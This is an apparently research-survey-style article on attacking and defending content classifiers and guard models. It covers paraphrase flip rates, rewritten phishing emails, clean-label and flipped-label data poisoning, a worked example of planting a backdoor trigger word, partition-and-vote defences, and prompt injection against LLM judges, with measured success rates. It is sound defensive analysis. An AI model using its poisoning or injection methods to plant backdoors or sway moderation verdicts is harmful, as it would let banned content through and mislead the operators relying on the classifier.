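|---|---|---|---|
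| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Most attackers want this change from unsafe to safe. It was easier to produce than the reverse, since only one in 400 of the responses that the model confidently labelled safe had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe.

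Part of this asymmetry may be regression to the mean. The guard models scored most responses as safe, so a response in the unsafe bin had an unusually low score. Another phrasing of it would tend to score closer to the average.

The models are sensitive to wording in refusals written by people as well as in Qwen's paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos checked a set of human-written refusals by hand, including "I apologize, but I'm not in a position to respond to that inquiry." Llama Guard 3 8B gave this refusal an average score of 0.997 across all the prompts, but for at least one prompt its score was 0.93 lower than that of the standard refusal.

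Independent evidence comes from Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, presented at ICML 2026. Five safety classifiers, at their default thresholds, rejected between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Those are false-positive rates, not flip rates, and the prompts came from test sets designed to provoke false alarms. Ranking each original prompt among its paraphrases by score is a more telling test. If wording made no difference, the original would be equally likely to land at any rank, but it wasn't for any of the five classifiers. A general difference between original and paraphrased prompts might explain some of that.

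### Training for a consistent score

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase in a set a similar score. This consistency training requires no human labels, because the target comes from the model's own scores:

1. The guard model scores each paraphrase, which gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ.
2. The procedure converts each probability to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
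3. It measures the skew of the log-odds from their quartiles. In the standard formula, this is (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₂ is the median.
4. It sets a target for the whole set. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is around the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is around the 75th. For a roughly symmetric set, it is around the 40th.
5. Training adjusts the guard model to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

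If five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the skew is about 0.85, strongly towards high scores, so the target is 0.25 and the model learns to treat all five as unsafe. A model trained towards the mean score of 0.52 would learn to call all five safe.

A classifier that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero. Something like this happened when Pinneri and Louizos tried the mean as a target. Flip rates often fell further than with the skew-aware target, but accuracy dropped, and for some models no responses remained in the confidently unsafe bin.

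With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 36.1% to 14.9% across all six models. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, rose for five of the six models and by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six.

### How much the training improved

The average flip rate is the unweighted mean of the three bins, so a bin with very few responses counts as much as one with very many. *Guarding the Meaning* doesn't give the bin sizes, but its percentages contain some clues. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate of 0.06% in the confidently safe bin requires more than 1,500 responses, because one flip among fewer would round to a higher figure. On the unsafe side, Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 59.09% of all the responses it had scored below 0.5, which matches 13 out of 22. The equivalent figures for the other five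 models also match fractions with denominators below 60, which would be unlikely if the groups contained hundreds of responses. The 50% in the table therefore probably comes from a bin with very few responses.

The paper's own comparison with temperature scaling exposes a further weakness in the average. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by the same constant. This can move a score closer to 0.5 but never across it, so no label changes. It nevertheless cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 20.3%, further than the training did, simply by moving responses from one bin to another. (The average after training may also contain a slip, since the three bin figures printed for the trained model average 27.8%, not 24.7%.)

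Splitting the responses at the threshold avoids this problem. Measured this way, training reduced Llama Guard 3 8B's flips from unsafe to safe from 59.1% to 50.0%, but increased its flips from safe to unsafe from 0.54% to 1.59%. Across the six models, flips from unsafe to safe fell from an average of 68% to 45%, while flips from safe to unsafe increased for five of the six.

Training can have reduced the share of all responses with a flip for Llama Guard 3 8B only if the original model labelled more than 1.8% of all responses unsafe. If the guess of 22 responses is right, the original model labelled at most about 1.4% unsafe, and training slightly increased the total number of flips. An operator might still accept the extra flips in order to miss fewer unsafe responses.

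The paraphrases are questionable because one small model both wrote and judged them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers counted pairs rated at least 4 as equivalent, but only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted met that threshold. Requiring 98% confidence raised this share to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

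Only about a quarter of those test pairs were equivalent, and a model asked for paraphrases should produce a higher share. If four out of five candidates were equivalent and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 96% of the accepted ones would be equivalent. A set of ten accepted candidates would still have about a one in three chance of including at least one that wasn't, and one is enough to register a flip.

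One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". These aren't equivalent, since the second allows authorised people to enter. Llama Guard 3 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. The trained model labels both unsafe, which is more consistent, but preventing unauthorised access isn't obviously unsafe.

If a guard model classifies most phrasings of a hateful response as safe, consistency training will teach it to classify the others as safe too. The BeaverTails results suggest that this wasn't the usual outcome. But both versions of ShieldGemma remained at about 49% accuracy after training, slightly worse than a coin toss, even though their average flip rates had fallen by about half or more.

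Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on styles not used in training, including legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates in the confidently unsafe bin fell for all six models, which is the best evidence that the training generalizes. But flip rates rose in 4 of the 18 bins, and 3 of those were confidently safe bins, which probably contain most of the responses. In these, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the 1B version, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. The fourth was Granite Guardian 8B's ambiguous bin, where the rate rose from 68.9% to 72.0%. None of these tests involved deliberate attacks, and training on paraphrases may not protect a classifier against other kinds of alteration.

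### Rewritten phishing emails

Liu and Stirewalt, at Washington State University, ran a small experiment that comes closer to a real attack. They reported it in a 2026 poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, which was not peer-reviewed. They used a dataset of about 82,000 labelled emails and a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifier detected 99.7% of the phishing emails in their original form, but 88.0% after another language model had rewritten them as polished professional messages. Per 1,000 phishing emails, it would have missed 3 before the rewriting and 120 after.

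Shortcut learning would explain this result well if the phishing emails in the training data tended to be clumsily written and the classifier had learned to flag clumsy writing. However, the poster doesn't state how many emails the model rewrote or whether anyone checked that the rewrites were still phishing. A rewrite that lost the request for a password might be harmless, and the classifier would then be right to let it through.

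Adding text avoids that difficulty because it leaves the original email intact. When Liu and Stirewalt put innocuous words at the start, detection fell to 95.9%, but a similar addition at the end only reduced it to 99.0%. They suggest that the classifier is especially sensitive to the opening of an email. Alternatively, DistilBERT normally processes no more than about 500 word pieces, so it may not have processed the words added at the end of long emails. Repeating the test on short emails would help distinguish these explanations.

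## Poisoned training data

Rewording leaves the classifier as it was. Data poisoning changes the classifier itself, so that it later mislabels posts that nobody has disguised.

### Flipped labels, correct labels and what they lead to

In label flipping, an attacker gets a wrong label into the training data, such as "allowed" on a banned resale offer. An outsider who can't control the labels has to use clean-label poisoning, which means writing or choosing texts for their content, with labels that no moderator would dispute.

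The resulting error can be targeted or come from a backdoor. In a targeted error, the classifier misjudges every post on some subject or from some kind of writer, and behaves normally otherwise. With a backdoor, the attacker decides when the error occurs by including a trigger in a post. Both can come from the same kind of learned association. If the forum's classifier has learned to ban posts that mention a cello, it makes a targeted error by banning innocent cellists' posts. A ticket seller can use the same word as a backdoor if the classifier has instead learned to allow any post that contains it.

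A backdoor is much harder to plant when the poisoned examples have correct labels. Gupta and Krishna showed this in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023). They trained BERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using a poisoned training set of about 60,000 examples. Fewer than 300 poisoned examples made the trigger work every time when their labels were flipped, but it took almost 3,000 when the labels were correct.

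When a plainly negative review containing an odd word is labelled "positive", only that word can explain the label. If the review is plainly positive, the rest of the text already explains the label, so training tends to give the odd word little weight. Gupta and Krishna cut the number of correctly labelled examples needed to about a fifth by first altering their wording so that a classifier misjudged them.

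On a spam filter, the simple version of the attack with correct labels needed more than 10,000 poisoned emails. By then the filter's accuracy had fallen from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop its owner would surely notice. With flipped labels, accuracy fell only to 99.2%.

### How outsiders' data gets in

A classifier trained on real posts learns from text written by strangers. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversaries can supply harmful examples whenever a developer collects training data from outside users. The forum gives them at least five ways to do this.

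| Route | What the outsider supplies | Who sets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped posts | The text | The operator's staff, or an existing classifier |
| User reports | A claim that a post breaks the rules | The person reporting, unless a moderator checks |
| Appeals | A request to reverse a decision | The moderator who hears the appeal |
| Synthetic variants | One original text, which a language model multiplies | The software, which copies the original's label |
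| Downloaded weights | A model that someone else has already trained | Whoever trained it |

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would reach a language model's training data. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed every later filter. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and their estimate may be too high because it ignores protections against automated posting that don't appear in a page's code.

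False user reports can add wrong labels to the training data. Appeals can bias the data even if everyone is honest, because users appeal bans but hardly ever appeal permissions, so nearly all corrections change a label to "allowed". A seller who appeals every ban can get a prohibited offer recorded as permitted when a moderator makes a mistake. A prompted classifier that uses a library of past cases has the same problem.

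Some operators have a language model write synthetic variants of a newly caught violation so that the classifier learns to recognise similar ones. If the original is poisoned, the variants may be too, so a single bad example can do more harm.

A forum that downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't see the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an attacker can exploit further training, including altered weights and adapters, which are small files that people share and attach to a larger model.

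Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that downloads a poisoned model because it did well on a benchmark. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to classify computer-security alerts as malicious or benign. For the poisoned versions, they mixed 1,000 correctly labelled alerts with 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were mislabelled as benign. Both poisoned models classified all of Alice's malicious test alerts as benign. The versions trained on clean data made the same mistake on 20% (Llama) and 71% (Qwen) of them.

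The error may not have been confined to Alice. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on the general validation set, where the untrained Qwen model had scored 17.3%. Those scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model had labeled every alert malicious and the poisoned models had labeled every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give a separate score for malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the poisoned models misclassified those too.

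### Sixty posts among six thousand

A word-count classifier is simple enough to show the effect of poison exactly. Suppose the forum trains one on 3,000 banned and 3,000 allowed posts. It gives each word a weight w, the log-odds that the word contributes towards "banned":

w = ln [ (b + 1)/(B + 2) ÷ (a + 1)/(A + 2) ]

Here b is the number of banned posts that contain the word and B is the number of banned posts in total, while a and A are the same counts for allowed posts. The added 1 is called add-one smoothing. Without it, a word that had never occurred in a banned post would have a weight of minus infinity, and one use of it would get any post through. (The denominators grow by 2 because a word can be either present or absent.)

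Suppose "cello" occurs in none of the banned posts and 3 of the allowed ones. Its weight is

w = ln [ 1/3,002 ÷ 4/3,002 ] = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.4

so the word counts slightly in a post's favour. Now someone gets 60 more posts into the training data, 1% of the original total. All of them contain "cello" and carry the label "banned". The weight becomes

w = ln [ 61/3,062 ÷ 4/3,002 ] = ln 14.95 ≈ +2.7

The classifier converts the sum of a post's weights, z, into a score s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, the weights of all the other words in a harmless question about a cello recital might add up to −2.0. The poisoning would raise z from −3.4 to +0.7 and the score from 0.03 to 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.5 the forum would delete the question.

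Rare features take fewer poisoned posts to corrupt than common ones. If the attacker had targeted a word that occurs in half the banned posts and half the allowed ones, the same 60 posts would have moved its weight from 0 to +0.02, about a two-hundredth of the shift for "cello". The first few posts also have a larger effect than later ones. Three raise the weight of "cello" to zero and five raise it to +0.4, but 600 would raise it only to +4.8.

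The forum would have trouble noticing because only three of its 3,000 original allowed posts mention a cello. If the classifier got all three wrong, its accuracy on the original data would fall by 0.05 percentage points.

The ticket seller can use the same arithmetic to create a backdoor. If the 60 posts are harmless and labeled "allowed", the weight of "cello" falls to −4.1. Suppose this classifier again gives the resale offer a score of 0.81 (z = 1.45). With the unpoisoned weights, adding "cello" would lower the score to 0.52, and the forum would still ban the post. With the poisoned weights, it would lower the score to 0.06. The attack works even if every label is correct, because a word-count classifier weighs each word separately, regardless of whether the rest of the post already explains the label.

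### The number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger training set mostly didn't dilute the poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. They repeated each setting three times, training 72 models in all.

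The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which included more than 20 times as much clean text.

The word-count classifier behaves in much the same way if the trigger never occurs in ordinary posts. Sixty poisoned posts then give the trigger a weight of about 4.1 whether the forum has 3,000 posts of each kind or 300,000. Posts without the word hardly affect the ratio, so extra clean data helps only if it contains the trigger with the correct label. Large language models learn in more complicated ways, but the comparison makes the result less surprising.

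Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a general model into an assistant or a classifier. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

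The fine-tuning experiment is a limited test of dilution, though. It always used equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests without a trigger, so the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. A forum that enlarged its training set would normally add banned posts too.

None of these models was a content classifier. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training survive realistic safety training. More complex behaviours may need more examples. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

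There is some evidence that later training can remove much of the effect of poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose, the largest model favoured the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary training on chat and safety examples, the gap was less than 3 points. A backdoor may last longer than a general preference like this one, because ordinary training examples seldom contain its hidden trigger.

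*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 1% of a guard model's update data produced false positive rates of up to 100% on targeted harmless text and false negative rates of up to 96%.

### Why a scan for words misses the poison

The 60 posts that biased the classifier against cellos could all be real resale offers for a cello recital, correctly labeled "banned". A moderator could read every one and find nothing to correct, because the harm comes from the training set as a whole, where cellos now appear in far more banned posts than allowed ones. This could happen without an attacker if a popular cello festival sold out and dozens of members tried to resell their tickets. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose developers have difficulty distinguishing poison from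 ordinary noise in a very large body of text.

A keyword rule only helps if someone already knows the keyword. A better scan would count how often each word occurs under each label and list the words most skewed toward one label. "Cello" would be on that list, with 60 banned posts out of 63, but so would "£", which is naturally common in offers. A person would have to judge which associations follow from the policy. For a one-word trigger, reading the list is probably worth an hour of a moderator's time.

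A trigger doesn't have to be a word. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to whole sentences and to writing styles. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern, such as a topic, rather than a fixed string. If numbered lists occurred mostly in banned posts, a capable classifier could learn to flag posts that contain them, and none of the words in the lists would look suspicious.

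Many known attacks are cruder than this and insert a meaningless token, which a scan for odd tokens can find. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) first used a model to pick out the word in each training example that looked most like a replacement. It kept the words that were strongly associated with one label, then checked whether deleting such a word changed the poisoned classifier's output. The method found every inserted trigger and removed 95% of the poisoned examples, with few false alarms.

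Oddness alone is a much weaker signal of poisoning. Gupta and Krishna ranked their training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Only 3 of the 100 sentences with the highest perplexity were poisoned, although every poisoned sentence contained a meaningless token. Reviewers would have had to read around 20,000 sentences to find 80% of the poisoned ones, because people also write plenty of strange sentences. *BFClass* did better partly because it also used the labels and the trained model's behaviour. It still needed a suspicious word to start from, which a trigger made of ordinary words would not provide. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concludes that none of the defences it reviewed works against every attack.

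### Checking, filtering and rewriting the data

Provenance checks record where each training example came from and who labelled it. The forum could then limit how many examples any one account contributes. With a limit of two, the attacker in the word-count example would need 30 accounts. If the forum later discovered the attack, it would need these records to delete everything from those accounts before retraining. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in, or flagging comments that appear between two visits to the same page, but they haven't tested either idea. Provenance checks make the attack harder for someone with many established accounts but don't prevent it.

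Data filtering removes examples that look wrong. Moderators who relabel a sample of the data will catch flipped labels in that sample but miss poison that is correctly labelled. General quality filters also do little to stop poisoning, since they are designed to remove spam and broken text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters judge the whole page, so a bad comment can pass if the article around it is good.

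Rewriting the training data is a more promising defence against odd triggers, because a language model asked to rewrite a sentence usually drops a meaningless token. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026), Halloran and Bhatt tested this against five backdoor attacks on four chat models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting every example before training reduced this to about 40%, and also showing the rewriting model similar harmless examples reduced it to 30.7%. In a timing test on one model, the whole process took 38.5% longer than training without a defence.

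These were chat models, and the method wouldn't transfer directly to a content classifier. Halloran and Bhatt instruct the rewriting model to remove harmful content. If it turned a resale offer into a harmless remark but the label stayed "banned", the defence would have created a mislabelled example. For a classifier, the rewrite must preserve the violation. Gupta and Krishna came closer to that by translating their texts into French and back.

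A faithful rewrite removes only what depends on exact wording. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them, while fluent claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. A topic would presumably survive even more often, since a good paraphrase preserves the topic.

### A vote among fifty models

Partition-and-vote training comes with a proof. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the procedure:

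1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, using nothing but the example itself.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each group.
3. Every model votes on a new text, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added example lands in one group, so it can affect one model and change one vote. The same holds for removing an example. Suppose the forum trains 50 models, and on some post they vote 40 to 10 for "ban". If an attacker changes 14 votes, the result is 26 to 24 and the forum still bans the post. A fifteenth would make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties. For two labels, the number of votes that can change without any risk is

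(winning votes − losing votes − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

which here is 29 ÷ 2, or 14. The verdict is therefore certain to survive 14 poisoned posts, whatever they contain. It needs no assumption about triggers, so it covers topics and styles as well as odd tokens. An altered example counts twice, because altering it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different group. The same vote withstands only seven alterations.

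The guarantee applies to one verdict at a time and covers fewer added examples when the vote is closer. The number also varies greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, but only nine on small photographs of objects. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, voting comes within a constant factor of the best tolerance any method could achieve, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

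Fourteen posts are 0.23% of the forum's 6,000. The 60 cello posts, scattered at random, would reach about 35 of the 50 groups, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to them. But the vote would probably still be correct. Each group has about 60 banned and 60 allowed posts. One poisoned post raises the weight of "cello" in that group's model to about +0.7, and two raise it to about +1.1. Neither is enough to ban the recital question, as long as its other words still add up to roughly −2.0 in the smaller models.

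Gupta and Krishna's spam-filter results with flipped labels show a similar benefit in practice. Attack success here is the share of all spam that gets past the filter when the trigger is added, including spam the filter would have missed without it.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary email | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Deleting odd words from the text | 65.8% | 21.5% |
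| Paraphrasing training data and new emails | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Vote of 5 models | 97.5% | 60.2% |
| Vote of 100 models | 95.5% | 12.9% |

The training data contained fewer than 300 poisoned emails, or about three for each of the 100 models. That is enough to put one in every group, so the proof offered no guarantee, yet attack success still fell by 87 points. Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned emails each model sees but leaves their percentage roughly the same. The drop is therefore consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number matters more than the percentage. With only five models, each may see up to 60 poisoned emails, and the attack still mostly works.

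The vote of 100 models wrongly labelled 4.5% of ordinary emails, compared with 0.6% for the undefended filter. Voting also lengthened training. On the film reviews, training 20 models took 13.2 hours, compared with 1.5 for one. Gupta and Krishna also trained a single model to imitate the 100, which needed less computation to run and did slightly better on both measures. But the voting proof doesn't cover that model, because it learns from the whole training set.

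Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, object that splitting text data by example tolerates too little poison, often less than 1%, so they split it by word. A fixed rule assigns every word in the vocabulary to a group, and each model receives only the words in its own group, sorted into a standard order. If "cello" is the trigger, it reaches only one model, however many poisoned posts contain it. Against one attack on film reviews that kept the labels correct, *TextGuard* held the success rate to 17.5%, while every other practical defence in the comparison left it above 90%.

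The drawback is that each model receives only a scrambled fraction of the post. In "I'm not selling my ticket", the words "not" and "selling" may go to different models, and a model that receives only "selling" has little chance of applying the ticket policy correctly. The guarantee also depends on the trigger consisting of only a few words. If the trigger were a topic such as classical music, it would involve dozens of words, spread across most of the groups.

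Neither kind of vote protects against poison in downloaded weights. The proof covers only poison that enters through the groups of training data. If the forum starts all 50 models from the same poisoned download, they can share one backdoor and all vote for the wrong label. Pei and colleagues leave poisoned weights to future work.

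## Instructions hidden in the text being judged

A forum that uses a prompted classifier may have no training data to poison, but it sends every post to a model that follows written instructions. A ticket seller therefore needs only an account to try instruction injection, by ending the offer with an order to return "allowed".

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives the policy and the post as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and colleagues have the model estimate P(y = 1 | q), the probability that the content violates the policy given the whole prompt q. The estimate therefore depends on what the post's author wrote as well as on the policy, and the formula does not give the policy precedence.

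A language model's architecture does not separate the policy from the post being judged. The model builds its representation of each token from the tokens before it, and it applies the same learned weights to the policy as to the post. Developers insert special tokens to mark where the operator's message stops and the user's begins, but the model has to learn from examples what those markers mean, as it does with any other token. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command.

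An instruction's position in the prompt doesn't show whether the operator wrote it. In the sample prompt from Liu and colleagues, the post and account details come after an opening instruction but before the review steps. A model that ignored every instruction after the start of the post would also ignore the operator's review steps.

A small trained classifier can't follow instructions in the text it scores. The word-count classifier from the previous section gave the resale offer a score of 0.81 (z = 1.45). If the weights of the words in the seller's order add up to −0.3, z falls to 1.15 and the score to 0.76, so the forum still bans the post. An order to ban the post would lower the score just as much if its words had the same weights. A seller could still get below the threshold by adding enough words with negative weights, whether or not they form an instruction.

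### Orders, arguments and quotations

| Post | Kind | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket offer with "sixty each" instead of "£60 each" | Rewording | Ban |
| The ticket offer, then an order to the classifier to allow it | Instruction injection | Ban |
| The ticket offer, then a statement that the £60 is a joke and the tickets are free | Argument for its own label | Ban if the statement is false, allow if it is true |
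| A question to the moderators that quotes the second post in full | Quotation | Allow |

Unlike rewording, injection can leave every word of the seller's offer in place and add an instruction meant to change the classifier's task. That instruction doesn't affect whether the post breaks the policy, so a good classifier would ignore it.

An argument is harder to handle because the classifier can't ignore it. Whether the tickets are free matters under the policy, and the post may be the only evidence. A classifier that ignored everything members wrote about their own posts would ban the member who really is giving tickets away.

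Injection also differs from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a chatbot produce something it should refuse. The ticket seller only wants the classifier to assign the wrong label. The two attacks overlap in practice, and some tools for one are also used for the other. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested guard models as injection detectors. For Qwen3Guard, it counted how many texts the model assigned to "jailbreak", the category closest to injection among the model's nine.

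The quotation is hard to classify because the policy permits the member's question even though it contains a complete offer and a complete order to the classifier. Testers who use such posts need the quoted order to be one to ban the post. If the order is to allow it, a classifier that follows the order returns the same label as one that understands the question.

A forum could also treat injection attempts as violations in themselves. It would then have to distinguish the seller's instruction to the classifier from the member's quotation of it, and language models did badly on quotation in the HateCheck results.

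### How often judges give way

Most of the measurements come from models that judge the quality of other models' answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested five such judges on general chatbot answers, answers based on web searches, multi-turn conversations and code reviews, with 50 prompts per task for each judge. An attack counted as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers.

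| Judge | Direct order | Order within misleading context | Text improved by automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about six or seven points either way, which is too wide to distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3 Opus. A plain instruction changed even these two judges' verdicts in about 30% of cases. The larger Gemma model did about as badly as the smaller one under the automated search.

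These rates don't carry over directly to a content classifier. Some of the changes may come from the added words rather than the instruction, since any insertion can move a score. A two-point shift also may not cross a classifier's threshold. All five models are old by now, with GPT-4 dating from 2023.

The entry for Maloyan in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues gives the same top rate of 73.8% for the same five judges, so it isn't independent confirmation. The entry adds that attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded, on average, 15 percentage points more often than attacks placed in the submitted text, which are normally the only kind a forum member can use.

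Other studies in the survey found higher rates. In one, inserted text written by optimisation made four open models choose the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time, while the best handwritten attack succeeded about 40% of the time. Another tested 15 attacks on 12 models and found that judges of translations were much easier to influence than judges of mathematical reasoning. Judges that score one text at a time, as content classifiers do, were also more vulnerable than judges that compare two.

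This evidence makes it likely that an unprotected prompted classifier will sometimes follow an instruction in a post, but it doesn't show how often current classifiers do so when enforcing a written policy. The survey's table of attacks includes one study of models that check content for safety as they score it, but that attack altered the characters in words, which is closer to rewording than to instruction injection.

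Moderation systems may also receive text that is meant to influence the verdict, such as a reviewer's comments. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that false reviewer feedback cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on one hate-speech dataset from 83.9% to 63.4%. They tested defensive instructions on two smaller models and found that these reduced the effect but did not remove it.

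### Why scanning for commands fails

An obvious defence is a keyword rule that searches each post for phrases that sound like orders to a model. It has the same faults as other keyword rules. An attacker can phrase an order in many ways, including as a polite request or in another language. Ordinary posts also often contain commands. The original ticket offer ends with "Message me if you want them", and a scanner that looks only at grammar can't distinguish this instruction to a human reader from one meant for the model.

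Some manipulation contains no command, so a scanner that looks for commands will miss it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe judges that checked whether answers were correct. Punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, with no answer attached, drew false approvals, sometimes in 80% of cases or more, even from GPT-4o and Claude 4. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) includes plain orders as well as insertions that imitate an editor's note or a label from an earlier check.

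Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own open-source detector, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three published collections. With only its phrase patterns switched on, the detector caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of those in which the order read like a normal request. The rate for the second kind varied from 12% to 75% across sets of tests.

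The overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the test contains. The same patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in a collection of mostly explicit orders, but only 1 of 60 in a collection of paraphrases and synonyms. An operator who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the protection.

### NotInject

Detectors trained on examples of attacks can catch more paraphrases, but they often learn to react to single words. The previously mentioned work by Li and Liu measures this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless inputs. They built it in three steps:

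1. They ranked words by frequency in known attacks and in ordinary requests, and picked out words that ranked much higher in the attacks.
2. GPT-4o mini removed words with no clear connection to attacks. Three people with security expertise then scored the rest, which left 113 trigger words such as "ignore".
3. GPT-4o mini wrote harmless sentences around these words. There are 113 inputs with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked them by hand.

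They compared detectors on NotInject, on ordinary harmless inputs and on real attacks. The figures are the percentages that each detector labelled correctly.

| Detector | NotInject | Ordinary harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
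| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o with a detection prompt | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |

The first four are open-source injection detectors, and all of them scored below 60% on NotInject, whose 339 inputs are all harmless. Prompt Guard wrongly flagged all but 3 of these inputs. Li and Liu compare the scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one input, but it missed 72% of the attacks.

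Trigger words don't explain all the false alarms. Fmops, Deepset and Prompt Guard also flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary harmless inputs, so they seem to flag most inputs. The reliance on trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, which passed 86% of ordinary inputs but only 57% of harmless inputs that contained trigger words. It labelled the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection.

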